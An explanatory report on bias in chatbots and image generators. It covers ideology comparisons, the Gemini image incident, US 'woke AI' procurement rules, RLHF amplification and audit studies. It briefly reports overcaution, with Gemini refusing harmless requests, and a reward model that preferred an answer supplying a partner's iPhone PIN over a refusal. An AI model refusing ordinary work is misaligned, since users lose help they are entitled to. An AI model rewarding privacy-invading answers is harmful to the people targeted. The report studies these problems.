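Outside researchers can rarely assign data or rules to commercial chatbots at random, so they compare finished products. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. It was first released as a preprint, and *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2026.

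The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with simple requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in whichever of the six official United Nations languages the model supported. This method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire, where small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

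The researchers labelled each person with positions from a list of 61, such as support for equality or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each position. Models and languages differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55 per cent of the variation. Western companies' models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and multiculturalism, and models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively unfavourable to them. These ratings are relative because the researchers subtracted the overall averages, so a below-average rating can still be positive.

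Ratings varied with the language a model answered in as well as its country of origin, and the contrast was sharpest when both differed. US models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably.

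Models from companies in the same country also differed. Among US models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive positions, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini. All these versions date from 2024, and newer models have replaced them.

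The language of the question cannot explain a difference between two models that both answered in English. But Google and xAI may have collected different text, filtered it differently, hired different raters and written different rules. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these choices. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the gap may reflect how each used the rating scale. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little. Their results show that the models differ in ways that often fit where they were made, but not that the models took on their creators' beliefs, as the paper's title suggests. The developers of Teuken, a German model, are on record as having designed it to reflect European values, and in French and Spanish it stood out at the pluralist end of the range.

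### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people. Users soon got images of Black Nazis and Native American Vikings. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Google gave an engineering explanation. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

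President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) describes a major AI model, without naming Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order attributes these changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

Both readings are partly right. Showing a range of people was a value judgement, and Raghavan defended it openly. Applying that judgement to the eighteenth century was probably an oversight, since the result embarrassed the company and served none of its stated goals. But oversights can also reflect priorities, and a team as worried about historical accuracy as about representation would probably have tested a request for a picture of the Founding Fathers before the launch.

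### Uneven judgements about violence

In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) suspected that similar corrections had affected OpenAI's text models. In their first experiments, they wrote sentences in the style of a young child and asked the models to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. GPT-3.5 always attributed "I love playing fotbal! Im practicing with my cosin Michael" to a girl. It went against the stereotype for 54 per cent of the stereotypically masculine sentences but only 5 per cent of the stereotypically feminine ones. For the later GPT-4o, the figures were about 25 and 3 per cent, with a non-binary writer counting as half a case.

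They then asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The table gives its average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last row comes from a longer story in which a bomb disposal expert needs biological data from a bystander under extreme stress.

| Act | Victim is a woman | Victim is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.0 | 3.3 |
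| Abuse | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Torture | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Physical violence by someone of the other sex | 1.8 | 6.4 |

GPT-4 rated torturing a woman as more acceptable than harassing her. The gap between men and women was large for harassment and abuse, but for torture it was too small to be statistically significant. Fulgu and Capraro argue that post-training caused this pattern, since harassment and abuse are central to public debates about gender and torture is not. People also rarely rank offences this way. In a survey that Fulgu and Capraro cite, only 13 per cent of participants considered rape worse than homicide.

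The researchers inferred their explanation from the models' answers, since they did not test a version of GPT-4 without post-training. The training text could have produced some of the pattern. Writers almost always mention abusing a woman to condemn it, whereas philosophers have long debated whether torture could be justified to stop a bomb. The researchers also repeated each question 20 or 50 times in the same words, which shows how consistently GPT-4 answered that question but not how it would answer a rephrased one.

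When Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank the acts directly, its rankings did not differ by gender and usually put killing first. This result fits better with a crude tendency to reject anything that contains certain phrases than with a coherent learned doctrine about the value of men and women. Still, if post-training created that tendency, someone decided which harms the model should learn to reject most firmly, and violence against men evidently got less attention.

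### The US order on "woke AI"

The executive order similarly describes a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Fulgu and Capraro had asked GPT-4 a version of this question, and it consistently answered "strongly disagree".

The order applies only to language models bought by federal agencies, which must meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them, so a company can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications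 or test results. If the company breaks the contract and fails to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) leaves the words "such as DEI" out of the neutrality principle. Agencies must ask sellers for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

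The guidance sets no passing score for neutrality. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires sellers to provide information. The firm still calls it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is such a large customer that it can influence how companies design their products. Critics at Lawfare object that companies can evaluate themselves and that the guidance largely exempts existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only where practicable or before extending them.

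Agencies spent much of 2026 putting the principles into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its buyers in May, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final language took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Also in October, the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance supporting the two principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, although Vought's requirements do not bind national security systems.

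### Can a developer be neutral?

Supporters of the order can argue that some requests have a right answer. The Founding Fathers were white men, so a picture that shows otherwise is inaccurate, whatever the artist's politics. Under the order, developers also only have to avoid intentionally adding ideological judgements, which sounds achievable.

Neutrality is harder to define when the facts do not settle the answer. In pictures of engineers or stories about them, a developer could aim to match the gender balance of the workforce or to show women and men equally often. Doing nothing is also a choice, and may produce only men. Buyl and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Michel Foucault and Chantal Mouffe to argue that neutrality is culturally defined, and that governments could abuse a duty to be neutral. The order, for example, lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the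 concepts that count as DEI, so a developer who trained a chatbot to avoid those concepts would be taking a side in a dispute about how discrimination works.

A more modest standard is consistency between groups, which audit studies can test. Vought's guidance mentions paired political prompts as one example of a bias test, and GPT-4's answers about abuse would have failed such a test for gender. But someone has to decide which questions should get matching answers. If one party's claim has much stronger evidence than its rival's, treating them alike would break the rule about truth.

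Buyl and colleagues would rather governments prevent a few companies from dominating the market and require developers to disclose the choices that shape a model's ideology. The order also supports disclosure. Publishing system prompts would have helped outsiders spot a rule like Gemini's if Google had written it in the prompt, but it would not have revealed the preferences in GPT-3's quality filter, because OpenAI never wrote them down as a rule about people.

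## How human ratings become a model's preferences

Developers cannot write a rule for every request a chatbot might receive, so they rely on human raters to judge qualities such as tone, tact and length. During post-training, these raters choose between pairs of answers. If many raters share a bias, the chatbot can learn it from their choices even if no one states it.

### From a choice to a score

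The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. A formula from the 1950s turns two scores into a prediction of what a rater will choose, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026):

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If answers A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 per cent. If A leads by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 2, it is 88 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

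Further training then makes the chatbot's high-scoring answers more probable. But the reward model predicts raters' choices imperfectly, and training on its scores without limit could make the chatbot write strange answers that no rater would choose. Developers therefore subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from their starting values.

This balancing problem has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to one. For any two answers, this means that

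new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/λ).

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. The best-known method is designed to reach the same solution as training with a reward model.

### How a mild preference grows

Suppose a chatbot can give the same advice in mainstream English, the variety that schools and newspapers treat as standard, or in African American English. Both versions are equally helpful, but raters choose the mainstream one 60 per cent of the time. To predict this, the reward model must score the mainstream version higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

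With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the mainstream version by exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either version before training, it afterwards writes the mainstream one about 98 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | Share of answers in mainstream English |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
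| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 60 per cent exactly and that training reaches the ideal solution, which real training usually does not. Real chatbots also rarely start from equal odds. If a user's dialect led the chatbot to write African American English 90 per cent of the time before training, the same training would leave it writing mainstream English in about 86 per cent of its answers.

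If 60 per cent of ratings favour mainstream English, all the raters may lean slightly towards it, or six in ten may always choose it and four in ten never do. The reward model learns to score mainstream English higher by the same amount in both cases, and in the second, the preference of the four in ten almost disappears from the chatbot's answers.

Hiring more raters does not solve this, because averaging does not remove a leaning they share. Extra ratings only measure the 60 per cent more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress from poor working conditions could also produce a shared leaning, if it pushes many raters' choices in the same direction. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

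### African American English in 17 reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 reward models that anyone can download favour mainstream English. The researchers took 1,843 requests from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the requests and answers into African American English using a set of rules that change the grammar and also some spellings, to reflect pronunciation. They then counted how often each reward model gave the better answer the higher score.

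All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated texts. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4, and 12 of them were statistically significant. Some of the new errors concerned safety. For example, when a request in mainstream English asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher. When the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

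Every reward model tested also tended to score the mainstream English version of an answer higher than the African American English version, even when the request itself was in African American English. Training a chatbot with these scores would push it to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

Results on human writing were much less consistent. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts, each made up of a real example of African American English, mostly from Twitter, and a person's translation of it into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no clear difference.

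Each test has a weakness that the other avoids. The human-written pairs are mostly social media posts with no request, unlike the text a reward model normally scores. The machine translations have the right form, but they can look like typing errors. One answer invites the user to "uploat" blood test results, which a reward model could mark down as a misspelling. In earlier research, students who spoke the dialect rated translations that used these spelling rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The tests are therefore good evidence that reward models lose accuracy on translated text, but not that they have a general bias against the dialect as people write it.

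It is unclear whether a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Mire and colleagues recommend that speakers of a dialect have a say in whether chatbots use it.

### Whose opinions score highest

Reward models score the opinions in a reply as well as its dialect. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. She converted the scores into percentages, as if each reward model were a population answering the survey, and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups.

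Some reward models matched people much more closely overall than others did, but their rankings of which groups they matched best were largely similar. Across all groups, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Their rankings of ethnic groups were much less similar, with a correlation of 0.3, so the study gives little support to any general claim about which race these models favour.

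A close match need not mean a shared opinion either. A reward model that hardly distinguished between the possible replies would produce nearly equal percentages, which would best match the most divided groups. Elle also tested for stereotypes by having each reward model score a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicted the stereotype and one that made no sense. Two of the models tended to score the stereotype highest, while several others showed no preference. Most of her data dates from 2024, and the models were already fairly old.

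*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used real ratings instead of surveys. The data came from PRISM, a project in which about 1,500 people around the world talked to chatbots, scored the answers and described themselves. The researchers measured how often nine reward models ranked two answers in the same order as each person did.

Agreement varied by ethnicity in all nine models. The gap between the best- and worst-matched ethnic groups ranged from 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points. For gender, the gap ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 points and was statistically significant in only four models. The ethnicity gaps are larger partly because there were more ethnic groups than the three gender groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest group tends to grow with the number of groups.

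In a second test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, then had reward models score the answers. The average score was −5.47 for answers given as a white person and −5.79 for those given as a Black or African person. Under the formula above, a gap of 0.32 means preferring the white persona's answer about 58 per cent of the time. This is close to the mild preference in the worked example, and training could magnify it in the same way. But GPT-4o wrote every answer, so if it wrote less fluently or more crudely when playing a Black person, the scores would reflect its caricature rather than the views of Black people.

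### What image reward models do to faces

None of these researchers trained a chatbot with the reward models they tested, so they could only infer how the models would affect a chatbot's answers. The effect is easier to see in pictures. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and one technique improves the picture by repeatedly adjusting the starting noise to raise a reward model's score.

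In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied this technique to three generators. For requests that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", they searched for noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender. They then raised the score and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. Software judged apparent race by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race.

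The table shows what happened to 461 pictures of Black people under five of the scoring methods. CLIP measures how well a picture fits a caption and did not learn from ratings. The control rewards only fine detail and did not learn from any data.

| Scoring method | Learned from ratings | Pictures classified as white afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Yes | 86.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 80.5% |
| CLIP | No | 32.8% |
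| Control | No | 10.4% |
| PickScore | Yes | 8.0% |

Most of the changes were towards showing a white person. With HPS and ImageReward, at least 96 per cent of the pictures that started with a white person still showed one at the end. Both also ranked pictures of white people highest when the caption was unflattering, such as "dishonest", so the effect did not depend on linking white people with good qualities.

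PickScore hardly changed Black people's apparent race, but it raised the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The reward models also tended to score male faces higher for mostly male jobs and female faces higher for mostly female jobs. However, they scored male faces higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs too, and the reverse did not happen in mostly male jobs.

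Abdel Magid and colleagues did not examine the raters. A reward model could learn to favour white faces from raters who prefer them. It could also learn this from raters who only care about sharpness, if the image generators that produced the sharpest pictures also produced mostly pictures of white people.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs ruled out differences in generator quality as an explanation for the rankings. People still tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when they were asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked to judge by aesthetic taste.

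The same preference appeared in reward models. The researchers altered 40 features of a face one at a time, including age, hair and attractiveness. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five reward models trained on ratings, but not in the two control models. When the researchers trained image generators with reward models, the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more female. They also asked one generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise to raise the reward score. The predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

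This is the most complete evidence linking raters to output in any of these studies, but the 47 people were not the ones whose ratings had trained the reward models. The exception among the five was ImageReward, whose raters were told to judge accuracy, image quality and harmlessness rather than taste. Better instructions may have reduced one bias, but ImageReward was one of the two models that turned most Black people white.

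In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced racial and gender bias through a similar process in video generation. They found that two large public collections of image ratings, including the ratings used to train PickScore, strongly favoured pictures of white people. Reward models trained on these ratings amplified the imbalance, and video generators trained with those reward models inherited it. This training also made the people in the videos look more consistent from frame to frame, which made the biased portrayals more stable.

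### Ratings or pretraining?

A reward model is usually built from a language model, so it already contains associations learned in pretraining. Its bias could come from those associations instead of from the ratings.

Christian and colleagues found clear evidence of this inheritance in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they recorded the score of each possible one-word answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Llama-based model gave its top scores to "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to "Love", although the same developer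 had trained both on the same ratings.

The underlying language models had the same leanings before any reward training. To test how long these leanings last, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same ratings and settings for both. With 77,000 rated pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset it. At that point, a reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two.

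The researchers did not test race or gender. Their categories are linked to gender, though, since psychologists have found that recommendation letters describe women as more focused on relationships and less on achievement than men. But nobody has shown that a chatbot trained with a Gemma-based reward model describes women differently from one trained with a Llama-based reward model.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested for racial and gender bias, and their results suggest that it comes from the ratings. They trained reward models on Reddit comments, treating the comment with more upvotes as the better answer. They then made two copies of an answer and began each with a different sentence, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." An unbiased reward model should choose each copy half the time.

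One reward model, trained on legal advice, scored an answer higher when it began "I am a woman." than when the same answer began "I am a man." about 90 per cent of the time. It scored "I am black." above "I am white." 79 per cent of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, which shows that the statement could outweigh the content.

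Before training on the Reddit votes, the underlying language models disagreed with one another. One strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", for instance, and another did the opposite. After training they converged, favouring "woman" consistently and "black" somewhat less consistently. Kumar and colleagues also trained the same language models on a collection of ratings from Anthropic, in which raters compared machine-written answers. The results for race were noisier, but they leaned the other way, towards "white" over "black".

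These are odd sentences for a chatbot to write, and Reddit votes come from volunteers rather than paid raters. Still, the comparison is good evidence about where this bias comes from, because it changes the ratings while keeping the starting models the same. Image reward models provide further evidence. HPS and PickScore both began as versions of CLIP, yet altering images to raise their HPS score turned 86 per cent of Black people white, compared with 8 per cent for PickScore. Pretraining alone is unlikely to produce such a difference.

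Both sets of findings can be true. Raters mostly compare whole answers to practical requests, and few of those comparisons depend on whether freedom is greater than love. The reward model therefore learns little about such questions from the ratings, and its leaning from pretraining may survive. When the rated answers differ in ways that correlate with race or gender, the model learns more from the ratings, which can override the earlier leaning. On present evidence, the racial and gender biases in these tests more likely come from ratings, and the differences in broad values from pretraining.

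The dialect results remain unexplained. Raters may have given lower scores to text in African American English. Reward models may also have had too few examples to learn from, since Mire and colleagues found very little of the dialect in the public collections of ratings. Or the underlying language models may process the dialect less accurately.

### Who the raters are

Even when a model's bias comes from human ratings, the raters' attitudes may not be the cause, because ratings also depend on the instructions and on which answers or pictures the raters saw.

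There is good evidence that raters' attitudes can affect their labels. In a 2022 study cited by Mire and colleagues, Sap and colleagues asked people to label how toxic posts were and measured their beliefs about race. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A developer who uses such labels to make a chatbot inoffensive could therefore teach it to avoid African American English. The study concerned toxicity labels, however, and these beliefs may have less influence when people choose the more helpful of two answers.

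Much less is known about who rates answers for commercial chatbots. Mire and colleagues note that developers and dataset creators have published little about these raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe them as paid workers, often crowdworkers or contractors, working under managed conditions. They also cite Santy and colleagues' finding that language datasets and models agree most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The ratings in Pick-a-Pic, the collection behind PickScore, came from anonymous visitors to a website, so nobody can work out the raters' racial make-up.

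Li and colleagues suggest that reward models match some regions better because many raters live where English is widely spoken and wages are low. This is plausible, but they had no information about the raters who trained the nine reward models. Elle's reward models came closest to less-educated Southerners, which the influence of educated Western raters alone does not easily explain.

PRISM recorded its participants' backgrounds alongside their ratings. With data like that, researchers could have two groups of people rate the same answers under the same instructions, train two reward models from the same starting point, one on each group's choices, and measure how the models differ. None of these studies did this, and for commercial chatbots only the developers know who the raters were.

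## How chatbots respond when only gender, race or dialect changes

Training text, developers' decisions and raters' choices all affect how a chatbot responds, but usually only its developer can examine them separately. Anyone can test the chatbot's responses with an audit study, which changes only one cue in a request, such as a name, and compares the answers.

### How an audit isolates the cue

The method comes from research on employers. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent fictitious résumés to American companies. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. The economists had assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

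In an audit, researchers write the requests themselves and change only a cue to a person's gender, race or dialect. The job, the experience and the rest of the wording stay the same, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the cue. Ordinary conversations with a chatbot differ in other ways too. If women get different career advice from men, they may have asked about different jobs or mentioned their children more often.

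A difference between two answers proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same request in different ways. Researchers therefore repeat each request and compare averages. If a chatbot advises asking for more money in about half of its answers, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between genders with 100 answers for each, but rarely a gap above 1.4 points with 10,000 for each. Because large audits can detect very small differences, the size of a difference matters as much as its statistical significance.

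A cue can also suggest traits other than the one being tested. A first name chosen to indicate gender may suggest an age, a social class or an ethnic group too. Researchers usually try several names for each group, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Advice on negotiating a job offer

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) analysed answers to 86,000 requests for advice on job negotiations. The first 6,000 were open-ended and modelled on what professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. They stated whether the job candidate was a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, and working in marketing, computer systems or consulting. The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men.

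The main test split 80,000 requests equally among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevented them from choosing one to fit the results. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate, such as equity and parental leave.

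All four models recommended higher salaries for men, though the size of the gap varied widely, from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues warn against relying on it because it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. With equal weights, Claude accounts for more than two-thirds of the combined gap, and the other three models average about $2,450.

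The models also suggested salary ranges that were $919 to $6,892 wider for men, and they gave men and women different rankings of what to negotiate. In the table, a number above 1 means the models tended to rank the item higher for women, and a number below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

| Item to negotiate | Odds of a higher priority for women than for men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
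| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Ten of the 25 items had a significantly higher priority for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

The open-ended answers had shown a similar pattern. Advice to women contained 80 per cent of all mentions of childcare support, while advice to men contained 89 per cent of the mentions of client engagement. These percentages show how unevenly the mentions were split between women and men, not how common they were. Women's share of the childcare mentions would be 80 per cent if 8 in 1,000 women and 2 in 1,000 men got such advice, and also if 800 and 200 did.

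To test whether the rankings matched traditional gender roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more strongly people associated an item with caregiving, the lower the models tended to rank it for men compared with women. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings and 0 would mean no relationship.

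The models may have predicted what women and men tend to want, since women may value flexible work more on average. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has expressed no preference is still discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research in which gender differences in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw the long-term cost in pay. Preferences explain the salary gap less well, because a woman who values flexible hours has no reason to want a lower salary target for the same job.

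The audit covers American jobs, requests in English and names typical of white Americans. It does not identify which stage of training caused the gap or show whether candidates would have followed the advice.

### Replies to different ways of writing

Most users never tell a chatbot their gender, but their writing may suggest it. In studies of English, women have on average used more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested whether such wording changes the help a user gets.

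Researchers took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one with more features associated with women and one with fewer. They then gave both versions to GPT-4 and to models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

Prompts in the style associated with women tended to get replies with shorter words and easier sentences, especially for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies were also slightly less formal. For emails, they scored 60.2 on a measure of formality, compared with 63.1 for replies to the other style.

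The researchers tested whether the models were simply copying the style of the request. The complexity of a request explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in the complexity of its reply, and usually much less. Part of the gap could also come from conversational text around the draft email, if the measurements included it. In one published example, the reply to the collective style opens with "I'd be happy to help" and a few more chatty words before the email begins.

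The rewritten requests were also somewhat artificial. Three people rated their realism from 1 to 5, and the versions associated with women averaged 3.35, compared with 4.33 for the versions associated with men and 4.37 for real requests. One rewritten request for a visa letter, for example, added "if it's not too much trouble" and "if it's okay with you". In WildChat, only about 5 per cent of full sentences contained a hedge and fewer than 1 per cent contained a tag question. Typical requests from women and men would therefore differ much less than these pairs did, and the effect on the chatbot's replies would presumably be smaller.

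Simpler writing is not necessarily worse, since many colleagues would prefer the easier email. In *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), Van Koevering recalls that an AI judge chose the output from the male style as more authoritative and competent "most of the time". The study's figures show a weaker preference for the male style. When GPT-4 judged 105 pairs of documents for competence, it chose the male style in 25 and the female style in 11, called 67 ties, and gave two unusable answers. No human readers compared the documents.

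The researchers also told GPT-4 to sign off with a typically female or male name, which had virtually no effect. Born and colleagues found that names did change salary advice, but the tasks were different. A request to schedule a meeting calls for much the same email whoever signs it, while salary advice gives the model more room to use assumptions about the person. An audit that finds no effect of names on one task is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

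### Stereotypes in stories from 23 models

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) changed the main character of a story, whereas the cues in the tests so far described a user or a job candidate. Each prompt gave one fact about the character, such as a religion, an income or a gender, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent the rest. With 79 possible facts, 36 situations and ten languages, each of 23 models wrote 28,440 stories, or about 650,000 in all.

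Software then extracted each character's traits, and the researchers looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. A pair counted if a trait was at least twice as common among characters with the fixed fact as among all characters, and if the pair passed a test of statistical significance. For example, if 3 per cent of all characters were Jewish, at least 6 per cent of the rich characters would have to be Jewish to meet the first condition.

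This produced 1,580 associations across all models and languages. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and it counted as harmful if their median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and more capable models did no better. Each model also produced about 200 harmless associations. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts.

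For a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten prompt languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as having little education, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that models associate with developing countries. An audit in English alone would miss many of these associations. Some, such as the link between women and administrative support jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

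Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so benefits commercially when tests find faults. They have published their stories, ratings and code, so others can check the results. The count compares the characters in a model's stories with one another, not with real populations, so some of the associations may be accurate. It also measures how many kinds of stereotype appear, not the share of stories that contain one.

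LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) linked the findings to criticism of Google over Gemini output that critics judged racist, a more recent controversy than the one over Gemini's historical pictures. Such an incident shows that a model can produce such output, but not how often. StereoTales is stronger evidence that the problem is general, because it tested models from ten companies and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

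### Dialect and hidden bias

Many models now do very well on tests that ask about stereotypes directly. One common test describes two people and asks, for example, which of them was lazy, without giving enough information to tell. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7 per cent on this test, according to a company document that Le Jeune and colleagues cite. Yet Anthropic's models, like all the others tested, produced harmful associations in the stories they wrote.

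The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, who helped develop the best-known test of implicit bias in people, called this gap "LLM hypocrisy" in a Social Science Space podcast, meaning a difference between what a model has learned and the answers it gives. Post-training can change a model's answers to direct questions about race while leaving associations from pretraining in place, much as Yahia and colleagues found in small models. This is a simpler explanation than the intention to deceive that the word "hypocrisy" suggests.

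In a widely noted study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts with the same meaning in African American English and mainstream English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with stereotypes more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people's views of African Americans. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' descriptions were much more positive.

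The models were also more likely to assign speakers of the dialect low-status jobs and, in hypothetical trials, to convict them or sentence them to death. Post-training based on human preferences improved what the models said about Black people but not how they judged the dialect.

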